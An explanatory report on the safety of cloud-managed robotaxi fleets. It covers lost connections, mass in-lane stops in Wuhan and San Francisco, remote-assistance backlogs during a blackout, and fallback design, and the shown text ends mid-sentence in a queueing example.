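# Safety and reliability of cloud-managed autonomous vehicle fleets run by self-adapting algorithms

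## What the cloud decides in an autonomous fleet, and what adapts

A cloud-managed autonomous fleet is a group of driverless vehicles that share one set of central computer services. Each vehicle has an onboard driving system, the software and hardware that perceive the road and steer, brake and accelerate. The operator's central services, called the cloud layer, dispatch the vehicles, route them, update their maps and software, restrict where they may go and connect them to human helpers. The best-documented fleets on public roads are robotaxi fleets. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs one in the United States, and Baidu (under the name Apollo Go) and Pony.ai run theirs mostly in China.

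Central management lets an operator correct a fault on every vehicle within a day, but a mistaken change can spread just as fast. A common-cause failure occurs when many units fail from one shared cause, such as the same software fault, and a cascade occurs when one failure causes others by adding load or errors elsewhere. A fleet's exposure to either depends on which decisions are made centrally and how much of the central software changes without anyone releasing a new version.

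### One trip, from request to drop-off

When a passenger uses an app to request a ride across Phoenix, a dispatch program in the cloud layer chooses one of the nearby cars, taking into account which districts will need a car next and which cars need charging. No car could make that choice using only its own sensors. Matching a car to a passenger takes seconds, while moving idle cars towards expected demand tends to take minutes.

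The company that dispatches the cars may not be the one that built the driving system. Baidu (2026) announced in August that passengers in Dubai who book an ordinary UberX or Uber Comfort ride may get an Apollo Go car. Uber's platform makes the match, Baidu supplies the driving technology, and a third firm, New Horizon Luxury Transport, operates the fleet. Riders in Atlanta also call Waymo's cars through Uber's app, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). In these cities, "the cloud" means the computers of at least two companies, and a fault in one company's computers can affect the cars through the other's.

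Once a car has a job, it needs a route. The route can come from the cloud, which has data on closures and traffic across the city, or from a computer in the car using a stored map. Operators publish little about which they use, so the division of labour is harder to see from outside at this step. Either way, the cloud supplies the map, and a change to the map alters every route that crosses the changed part. A route may change several times in one trip, so this adaptation happens over minutes.

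The map also records the conditions under which the cars may drive. An operator approves its driving system for certain roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, together called the operational design domain, and the cloud layer can narrow that domain while the cars are out. Waymo describes an example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and applied the new limits to all 3,791 vehicles.

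A moving autonomous car makes nearly all its immediate driving decisions on board, such as where a cyclist is heading, whether a gap is wide enough and how hard to brake. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts control decisions in such machines by how soon they must be made: milliseconds for stabilising the machine, seconds for supervising its safety, minutes for optimising a plan, and far longer for training a model. The review draws on work in factories, drones and energy systems as well as transport, and does not survey robotaxi companies, but its conclusion fits them. Fast safety loops usually need authority in or near the machine, while the cloud suits data-heavy work with a long horizon, such as coordinating a fleet. The delay of a radio link explains much of this division. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres in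 a second, so a one-second delay that is harmless for a map update can be very dangerous in an emergency stop.

When a car's software cannot resolve a scene, such as a lorry unloading across both lanes, the car can ask for remote assistance, in which a human elsewhere gives advice but the car keeps control of its own driving. Waymo has about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Waymo gave these figures to Senator Ed Markey, who had written to the major companies. Seven companies replied, but none disclosed how often their helpers step in. Response times and network delays differed between companies, so any typical timescale is a guess, though seconds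 to a few minutes seems plausible.

If advice does not arrive, or the vehicle itself has a fault, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot continue its trip. The onboard driving system has to do this alone, because a lost connection may be the reason for stopping.

At the destination, the car itself chooses where to stop at the kerb. The cloud layer then sends it to another passenger, a charger or somewhere to wait, and the operator collects recordings from the trip. Weeks later, those recordings may lead to an over-the-air update, a software or data change sent wirelessly to the vehicles.

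The cloud decides whether a car drives, where it goes and which software it runs, while the car controls how it moves. There is no evidence that any road fleet is steered from the cloud. Controlling movement on board partly limits what a fault in the cloud can do, but a car with excellent brakes will still follow a bad map or a bad rule about which roads are open.

### What counts as self-adaptation

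A self-adapting algorithm changes its own parameters or rules in response to data gathered in operation, so the same inputs may later produce a different output. Fleet software that routes cars around a traffic jam does not adapt in the sense that concerns safety engineers, because it applies an existing rule to new inputs.

A self-adapting system is usually described as a loop that IBM researchers set out in the early 2000s for computers that manage themselves. Software monitors the system it manages, analyses the readings for signs that something should change, plans a change and executes it. All four steps use shared knowledge, so the loop is called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. In a robotaxi fleet, the readings would be trip logs, sensor recordings and calls for help. The knowledge would include the map, demand forecasts, current limits and the algorithms'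 parameters. Execution would mean sending a new instruction to a dispatcher or a new file to the cars.

Waymo's handling of freeway construction zones in May 2026 had every element of the MAPE-K loop, but a committee and a team of engineers did the analysing and planning. The fleet adapted without needing a self-adapting algorithm. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, as Waymo recounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). New software began to reach the cars on 16 June, and freeway trips resumed on 25 June. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter such a zone.

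Some arrangements are hard to classify just by watching the cars. Waymo's weather controls, for instance, might switch restrictions on and off automatically as the forecast changes. That would be ordinary automation if the thresholds stayed where engineers put them, but self-adaptation if software changed them in response to last month's floods.

### Three speeds of change

New versions of the driving software are released slowly. Engineers retrain or rewrite parts of it away from the road, test the result, freeze it and send it to the cars. They may use reinforcement learning, which trains an algorithm by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. Much of this practice takes place in simulation. Baidu launched a simulator called Apollo World on 3 November 2026. Baidu says it can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day and is already used to train the Apollo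 Go fleet, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. A car on the street doesn't benefit from this training until it receives a new release.

Operators can use a staged rollout, sending a release to a small share of the vehicles first and then to more if no problem appears. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists Waymo's dates for one such sequence. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the driving system predicts what other road users will do, and it went into broad use in mid-September. The change made some cars pull away from stopped school buses too early. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a hotfix outside its normal release schedule, and after validation it deployed the fix in increments from 5 to 17 November.

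Maps and operating limits can in principle change within minutes, and in the recorded cases they changed within a day or a few days. These changes are quick because they don't require new driving software. A car needs no new skill to stay off a freeway, for example. Waymo combines quick restrictions with slower software updates. In the construction-zone case, it restricted operations within a day of the Bay Area events and kept the restrictions in place for four weeks while it was still preparing the new software.

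A restriction can be imposed quickly and still fail to prevent the problem it targets. Waymo narrowed its freeway operation on 6 November 2026 to keep cars out of closed lanes. Three more cars drove into a construction zone on 9 November, and the company added restrictions over the next two days, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recall papers. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

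In the same period, Waymo sent out an over-the-air update for cars that lost sight of a police officer directing traffic. The rollout began in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Comparing the dates shows how much the two speeds differ.

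| Waymo's change | Kind | Start | All affected vehicles reached | Vehicles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus hotfix | Software | 5 Nov 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 | 3,067 | NHTSA |
| Flooded-road limits | Map and weather rules | 20 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 3,791 | NHTSA |
| Construction-zone update | Software | 16 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 3,871 | NHTSA |
| Hand-signal update | Software | mid-Sept 2026 | 6 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | AutoSpies; The Straits Times |
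| Closed-lane limits | Operating limits | 6 Nov 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Tiền Phong |

All of these changes come from recalls, which concern safety defects. Routine releases and map edits have no comparable public record, and they may follow quite different schedules.

Online learning needs no rollout at all. A deployed algorithm updates itself from each new batch of operating data, without a separate release. Suppose a dispatcher keeps an estimate of how long a pickup takes in each district, and after every pickup moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the time it has just recorded:

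new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (recorded time − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 6 minutes and a pickup takes 16, the new estimate is 7, and the dispatcher uses it for the next request from that district without anyone having tested it. This hardly matters for one number in one district. But when a dispatcher has many thousands of such numbers, each affecting where cars go and therefore what data come back, it can become a program that no engineer has examined within a week, even though engineers approved the rule that updates the numbers.

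This is hard to reconcile with the way operators show that a system is safe. They can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but the tests behind it apply to a particular version. One response is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor checks a complex controller in operation and overrides unsafe commands. Ali and colleagues regard any model that the cloud trains or updates as safety-relevant software that needs validation, rollback and audit. How to do this is fairly clear for a numbered release but much less clear for a stream of small updates, since there may be no obvious version to roll back to.

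The public record covers these speeds unevenly. Waymo documents both software releases and limits pushed to its cars, at least where a defect obliges it to file with the regulator. Baidu's account of Apollo World concerns training. Neither company mentions online learning in the dispatch of driverless cars in the statements cited here, and there is no evidence that any operator's driving model updates itself continuously on the road. Driving models probably do not update this way, since Waymo describes its own practice as validated releases. The lack of public evidence is a weaker sign that dispatch algorithms do not learn online, because they are commercially sensitive, changes to them need not lead to a recall, and ride-hailing companies with human drivers have already used dispatchers that learn.

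### How large the fleets are

The figure of 4,488 vehicles for Waymo comes from press accounts of two recalls that the company filed on 19 November 2026. AutoSpies and Tiền Phong both report it, the latter citing the motoring site Carscoops. A Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms the two filings and their date but gives no vehicle count. The number is plausible given Waymo's earlier filings with the regulator, which covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, 3,791 in May 2026 and 3,871 in July 2026. Those counts are defined slightly differently, because the May filing includes two generations of the driving system and the other two include only the fifth. A recall also counts vehicles whether or not they carry passengers that day, which may be why InsideEVs puts the fleet at around 4,000.

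The evidence for the plan to reach 20,000 cars is weaker. Ramirez's Reuters article, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, relays a report by the news site Semafor, which cited people familiar with the matter. According to that report, Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, with the help of a $5 billion loan. Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters. The 2026 target already looks hard to reach. The fleet count rose by about 1,400 between the recall of late 2025 and those of November 2026, and it would have to rise by roughly another 3,500 in six weeks to reach 8,000 by New Year.

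Apollo Go's current size is uncertain. Baidu said in May 2025 that it had deployed over 1,000 fully driverless vehicles, according to Gasgoo's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides* (2025), and the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* gave the same round number nearly a year later. The Wuhan outage led to a safety review, during which hundreds of Baidu's cars left the city's streets; some had begun to return by July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Baidu (2026) lists 30 cities and about 34 million autonomous kilometres among its robotaxi highlights, but no vehicle total. That is about 370,000 kilometres a day, which would take about 1,500 cars if each covered an assumed 250 kilometres a day.

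Pony.ai, which is more forthcoming, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. That is well above Baidu's last stated total, though The Straits Times still describes Apollo Go as China's largest robotaxi operator. *75 % mehr Umsatz* also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035. Those would presumably belong to several operators. The effects of managing a million cars with one cloud layer can therefore only be inferred from fleets of a few thousand.

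### Larger centres: warehouses and China's connected roads

Amazon offers the closest working precedent for tight central control. The company announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. For the mobile robots that carry shelves and goods, central software decides much more than a robotaxi's cloud layer does: which robot fetches which load, what path it takes across the floor, and how it shares that floor with the others. The robot handles its motors and stops for obstacles. (Amazon's DeepFleet models are meant to improve the routing.)

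Amazon's million robots are spread over more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,000 each, and robots in different buildings never compete for floor space. The traffic problem at a single site is therefore closer in size to Waymo's whole fleet than to a city with a million driverless cars. A warehouse is also much easier to operate in than a road, because Amazon controls the floor, keeps people away from the moving robots, and can halt an area without leaving passengers in a traffic lane.

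By contrast, China's vehicle-road-cloud programme, for which ministries named a first group of pilot cities in 2024, has broad coverage but exerts little control over vehicles. Roadside cameras, radar and radio units monitor junctions and exchange data with passing vehicles. They are connected to a tiered cloud platform. Servers near the roadside combine sensor readings quickly enough to warn a driver or a driving system, regional platforms manage traffic across a city, and a central tier gathers data from the regions.

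The platform mainly sends vehicles information, such as the time until a light changes, the presence of a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, or a recommended speed. Where the platform is connected to the traffic signals, the city can also retime the lights. The vehicles come from many manufacturers and control their own steering and brakes. The architecture's designers foresee a later stage in which the platform also plans the movements of several vehicles together. The platform would then make choices about gaps and right of way that a robotaxi now makes on board, and would have to deliver them within seconds or fractions of a second.

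## Lost connections and vehicles that stop in the road

The cloud layer sends everything to the car over a mobile network, and some messages arrive late or not at all. The car may be in a tunnel, a football crowd may be using up the capacity of the nearest mast, or the operator's own server may have crashed. The effect of a late or missing message depends on what it was for and what the car can do without it.

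### How a link fails

Links tend to get worse before they fail. The onboard software and a server detect this by exchanging heartbeats, short messages sent at fixed intervals to show that both ends are working. Suppose a car sends one each second. In good coverage, the reply might take 50 milliseconds. In a crowded part of the network, it might take 200, then 600, and the gaps between replies become uneven. Video from the car's cameras usually degrades first because it needs far more capacity, so a remote helper may be looking at a frozen picture while the heartbeats still get through. If a set number of replies in a row fail to arrive in time (a timeout), the driving system treats the link as lost and starts its fallback, the manoeuvre its engineers chose for this case.

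A short timeout produces false alarms. If the network loses one heartbeat in a hundred at random, three misses in a row happen about once in a million heartbeats. Each car sends 86,400 a day, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would make about 86 needless fallbacks a day. Waiting for five misses would cut that to about one every four months and delay each fallback by two seconds. But real losses come in clumps. A car that misses one heartbeat in a tunnel will probably miss the next twenty, and a timeout of a few seconds is too short to cover that gap. Operators can instead mark known dead spots on the map or fit each car with modems for two networks.

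Neither measure helps if the failure is at the operator's end. Replies stop whether the car's modem dies, coverage drops out or the operator's server crashes, so the onboard software cannot directly determine whether one car has lost contact or the whole fleet has.

### Why delay matters more for some jobs

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (about 56 mph) covers 6.25 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. If a remote helper is steering it, each correction takes effect more than a car's length past the intended point. Nobody would notice the same delay if the helper were advising a stopped car on which side to pass a parked lorry.

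| What the cloud supplies | Effect of a 250 ms delay | Effect of a minute without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes and operating limits | None | The car drives on old data, which is harmless unless something has just changed |
| Dispatch | None | The next passenger waits |
| Advice to a stopped car | None worth noticing | The car stays where it is, perhaps in a traffic lane |
| Remote steering at 25 m/s | 6.25 m of travel | Nobody is driving, unless the onboard system takes over at once |

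Operators differ in which of these jobs they give to people. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, uses the phrase "remote facilitation of the driving task" for both remote driving and remote assistance. It describes the person who helps an Apollo Go car as a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre. Any steering by that person would be as sensitive to delay as a cloud service's steering of a fleet, although taking over one car that needs help is otherwise very different.

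Delay does more than shift each correction down the road, since it can also make the steering unstable. Let x(t) be the car's distance from the centre of its lane at time t. Suppose the helper moves the car back towards the centre at a speed proportional to the error on the screen, and the error on the screen is d seconds old. Then

x'(t) = −k x(t − d)

where k measures how strongly the helper corrects. With no delay, the error shrinks smoothly to nothing whatever the value of k. With a delay, the helper goes on correcting after the car has reached the centre, because the screen still shows it off to one side. The loop is stable as long as the product of k and d is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value the car weaves from side to side by the same amount for ever, and above it every swing is wider than the one before.

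The limit is the point at which the car can keep weaving steadily. If x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast the car weaves, its rate of change is −ω cos(ωt − π/2). By the equation, this must equal −k cos(ωt − ωd). The two match when ω = k and ωd = π/2, so kd = π/2.

Suppose a car has been running half a metre to the left of centre, and a helper corrects it with k = 2 per second. If the delay is 250 milliseconds, kd is 0.5, and the car is back at the centre within about a second, after overshooting by about 2 centimetres. If the delay is one second, kd is 2, and the car swings to 75 centimetres right of centre, then to just over a metre left of it, and the swings keep growing. A car 2 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so the second swing takes it over the line.

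The helper could steer more gently. With k = 1 the loop is stable again at a one-second delay, but gentle steering is not much use when a pedestrian steps into the road. The π/2 limit is also optimistic for real cars, because turning the wheel changes the direction of travel before it changes the position in the lane, and because the delay on a mobile network varies from moment to moment.

Because the onboard driving system runs this loop without a mobile network, a car travelling at 25 metres per second can lose its connection to the cloud and still stay in its lane. Its designers have to decide what it should do next.

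### Stopping, pulling over or finishing the trip

Stopping in lane is the least demanding fallback for the car. It requires brakes, hazard lights, power and enough perception to follow the lane while slowing down. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 12.5 seconds and 156 metres to stop. Stopping in lane is sensible when the fault is in the driving system itself, for example if the sensors have failed, because driving any further is risky. On a fast road, however, the passengers could be hit from behind.

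To pull over, a car needs almost all of its driving system working. It has to detect vehicles approaching from behind in the next lane, judge a gap, change lanes (perhaps twice) and find a place where it is allowed to stop, preferably using a stored map. On an elevated road without a shoulder, it may have to drive to the next exit.

To finish the trip, the car also needs a stored route and map for the remaining distance, and a rule for what to do if it meets a scene it can't resolve and can't contact anyone for help. Its driving limits may also be out of date, and the operator couldn't call it back. For example, the flood restrictions that Waymo sent out on 20 April 2026 would not have reached a car that had lost contact that morning.

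Whether a car should stop when it loses its connection depends largely on whether the lost link is a sign of another problem. It usually isn't. There is still a respectable case for stopping at once, because a failing onboard computer may also stop exchanging heartbeats, and an operator who suspected an intrusion might well want the cars to halt. But a car can test its own sensors, computers and brakes without a network. If they pass, it has lost only information and advice, and stopping in a lane of fast traffic to wait for them is risky.

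A mandatory national standard being drafted in China is closer to this second view. Its text, finished on 16 June 2026, requires a driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy locally when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

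Wuhan police began to receive calls at 8.57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Baidu ran hundreds of cars in the city, and police said more than 100 of them stopped, the Los Angeles Times reported. A traffic officer said "at least 100" in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). iFeng's commentary gives 80 to 100, and Carscoops (2026) gives as many as 200. The police figure seems the most reliable, since officers were going from car to car.

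Some cars stopped on the city's ring roads, parts of which are elevated. Lu Guanggu's car stopped on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reported that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, that customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and that the app kept showing the trip as active. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. In *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report by HK01, a passenger named Lu with a closely matching story says the car drove itself to the edge of the road at about 10 p.m., after almost two hours. That would mean the car stopped an hour before the first call to the police. More probably, the two hours ended at about 11 p.m., when police and an Apollo Go driver reached him.

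Some passengers reached help more easily than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats an account first published by Red Star News, in which a passenger's car stopped just after a corner and the screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, and walked away. By contrast, iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who was cut off every time they pressed the emergency button and had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

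Reports differ on whether any cars collided. According to HK01, the police notice said nobody was hurt and did not mention a crash. Reuters verified a video of stalled cars obstructing traffic but did not report collisions. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported multiple rear-end collisions, and Wang mentioned videos of cars hit from behind. Some crashes very probably happened, since several outlets describe them and one reporter posted footage, but there is no reliable count. The lack of injuries seems partly due to luck.

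### What stopped the cars

Within hours of the outage, the police made a preliminary judgement that a "system failure" had caused it. They did not specify which component had failed, and the term could cover a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the network between them.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had more likely lost their connection to Baidu's backend than had a driving software failure, because so many stopped together. Some of what passengers heard supports his view. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice message gave a "network issue" as the cause, and the agent who answered the SOS call from the other car also spoke of a network fault. But the screen in that car had shown a driving system malfunction. iFeng's commentary states that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped under a minimal-risk rule,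 but it gives no evidence.

If a link did fail, the fault was more likely in a server, or in Baidu's connection to it, than across the whole mobile network. An SOS call that connects within seconds needs a working radio link, and a voice message about a network issue presumably does too.

An unnamed industry insider told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that something unexpected had probably triggered a safety self-check, and that the cars had stopped as a precaution to protect their passengers. HK01 and FintecDaily both relay this account. It is compatible with the lost-link theory, although the two are often presented as rivals. A timeout could have triggered the self-check, which would then have stopped the cars.

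A third account comes from NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters. It describes a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers, without authorisation, had ordered moving cars to stop where they were to collect data. Carscoops repeats the claim from an unnamed source, possibly the same one. If the claim is true, the link worked and delivered a bad order. Spare modems and longer timeouts would not have helped, but an onboard rule against obeying a stop order in a fast lane might have.

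Two passengers' recollections do not fit this account well. A woman named Zhou told reporters that her car had been warning of a problem since she got in, and drove for more than ten minutes before it stopped on a raised road. The passenger who used the SOS button said the car had been jerky from the start. Problems that build up gradually seem more consistent with a degrading system than with a sudden order. But both passengers were recalling a frightening evening, and the vehicle logs that could show what happened are not public.

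The cause was almost certainly in a central system or in software the cars shared, because more than 100 cars in one city are very unlikely to develop separate faults on the same evening. Lu's car later moved to the roadside, so either its driving system or a remote driver could still control it. The evidence doesn't show whether the cars lost their connection or received a mistaken command.

The authorities have not publicly established the cause either. A city transport official said on 2 April that the findings would be made public, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In July, The Straits Times reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, and FintecDaily reported the same in September. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article of 27 November on a Chinese business site, still gives none. By then the authorities had frozen new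 robotaxi licences and begun issuing them again, and Baidu was running road tests in one Wuhan district before a phased return to commercial service. Some passengers could already book rides in the outer districts in August. That month Baidu also changed its terms of use, which now list network failures, interrupted communication and power failures among the risks a passenger accepts by ordering a car.

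### Cruise's lost servers in San Francisco

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had similar trouble in San Francisco in 2022, and its loss of contact is better documented. That July, Wired reported from internal documents that Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes on 18 May while the cars sat in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were, speak to the people in them, or use the remote system with which they normally moved a stopped car to the side of the road. On 28 June, nearly 60 cars stopped over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a Cruise server, and a cluster of them blocked a street.

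The tool for helping the stopped cars in San Francisco relied on the same connection that had failed. Any fallback that ends with "wait for remote assistance" has this weakness when a lost connection causes the stop. The Wuhan case is less clear, because the passengers who could not get through may have had a broken connection or there may have been too many other callers.

Stopping in the road was also less dangerous in San Francisco, where California allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers without a driver only at night and at no more than 30 mph. A car that stops on a city street in those conditions is mostly a nuisance, though a serious one if it blocks a fire engine, while stopping on an elevated ring road endangers the people inside.

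### One stopped car and a hundred

Engineers who choose stopping in lane as a fallback are usually thinking of a single car, for which it can be reasonable. Other traffic steers around the car, police or the operator's crew arrive fairly soon, and the risk while it waits is small.

This reasoning depends on cars failing independently. If each of 500 cars loses its link and stops for one hour in every 1,000, and the losses are independent, an average of 0.5 cars are stopped in the road at any time, and five or more are stopped at once in only about one hour in 6,000. If all 500 instead depend on one server that is down for one hour in every 1,000, the average is the same, but the whole fleet stops together for that hour. A safety analysis based only on the rate of stops per car would give the two fleets the same score.

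The expected number of collisions also grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because crews take longer to clear each one. Suppose a car standing on a fast road has a 1% chance of being hit in each hour, and a crew normally clears it in 20 minutes. The expected number of collisions is then about 0.003. If 100 cars stand on such roads for two hours each, as Lu's did, the expected number is 2, which is 600 times as many collisions from 100 times as many cars. The 1% is invented, and many of the cars in Wuhan were presumably on slower streets, but the 600-fold increase does not depend on the 1% figure.

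Blocked roads slow the rescue further. Drivers can avoid one stalled car by taking a parallel street, but when 100 cars stall, that street may be blocked too, and the recovery trucks have to get through the same jam. In Wuhan, police and Apollo Go staff evacuated the passengers car by car and towed the vehicles away, which took until the early hours of the morning.

Analysts cited by TechNode suggested that the cars' "safe stop" may not have been designed with the traffic effects of a large-scale failure in mind. Baidu had already seen the problem on a smaller scale in July 2024, when several of its cars stalled in Wuhan's streets and held up traffic, according to FintecDaily.

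The obvious remedy is to have cars pull over by default when they lose the link but pass their own checks, and stop in lane only when they can't trust their sensors or computers. If a lost link caused Lu's stop, this would probably have spared him most of his two hours in the traffic. But 100 cars looking for space on the same short stretch of hard shoulder would soon fill it, and some would have to drive on without supervision to find a space. A car that has lost its connection to the cloud also can't learn from it how many others are pulling over, so any limit on simultaneous stops has to rely on information the car already carries or can get from vehicles around it.

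## Overload when many vehicles need the cloud at once

Even when the connection works, remote staff and computers can fall behind if hundreds of cars need help within a few minutes, leaving the cars waiting in the road. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

That Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Before crossing, a car may ask a remote agent to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some replies came late enough to add to the congestion.

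Waymo gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that permits driverless passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the blackout area, Waymo (2026) told the commission. For the first few hours they had no notable difficulty with dark signals. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above its usual level, and some cars stayed at junctions until a reply came. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or bring them back to their depots. (It had begun to recall some at about 3 p.m., because its own facilities had lost power.)

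In those 11 hours, the vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and somebody retrieved the car in at most 64 cases. Waymo withheld the stoppage figures at a conference with the commission on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released them three weeks later and warned that they include waits in ordinary traffic, so they give an upper limit of about one long stop for every four dark signals the cars crossed.

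City departments counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city's count is more credible because its own staff moved the cars, but both counts are probably too low because crews had more urgent work than filing reports.

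Some blockages were unrelated to the backlog. At 2.20 p.m., well before the surge, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car that was in their way.

The hotline, which the city needed for clearing stuck cars, seems to have failed for the same reason as the help for the cars. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had delayed both. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up phoning Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road.

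Waymo traced the backlog to confirmation checks it had introduced early on, out of caution, when it had far fewer cars. After the blackout, it said it was adjusting them to its current size. By the end of January, it had added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.

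The second change lets cars handle more crossings without a human check. The added risk depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, a figure missing from both of Waymo's accounts. For example, the four-way-stop rule is wrong at a dark junction where an officer is directing traffic, as police did at some junctions during the blackout. Waymo's recall of November 2026 partly concerned such junctions, though Hogan did not link it to the blackout.

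A map of blackouts does not help in other emergencies, either. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, this time because of flooding. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described cars blocking flooded junctions but did not mention a backlog of requests.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, called the blackout an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In his view, the cars' software had not failed. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

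Software and management are hard to separate here, because the rule that made a car send a request and wait was software. But Koopman seems right about the timing. Suspending a service stops new trips, but a car driving to a depot still has to cross dark junctions and may still send requests about them. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. People may have reported late, but the pattern also fits a backlog that the suspension could not clear quickly.

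### A worked example with 800 cars and 70 agents

To see how such a backlog behaves, suppose 800 cars are in a blackout. Each drives for 180 seconds, then stops, sends an agent a question and waits for the answer. Each answer takes an agent 60 seconds, and 70 agents are on duty. All four numbers are invented, although 800 is close to Waymo's 829 vehicles and 70 matches the number of agents Waymo has on duty for its whole fleet.

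Engineers call this a finite-source queue, because the questions come from a fixed number of cars and a car waiting for an answer can't ask another question. The agents can give 70 ÷ 60 = 1.17 answers a second. If no car had to wait for an agent, each would ask once every 240 seconds, and 800 cars would ask 3.33 questions a second, nearly three times what the agents can handle. A queue therefore builds up. As it grows, fewer cars are driving and asking new questions, until questions arrive only as fast as the agents answer them, at 1.17 a second.

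From then on, each car gets one answer every 800 ÷ 1.17 = 686 seconds. It drives for 180 of those seconds and is stopped for the other 506, waiting 446 seconds for an agent and then 60 for the answer. At any moment, 210 cars are driving, 70 are with an agent and 520 are waiting for one.

The general formula for the length of a stop is

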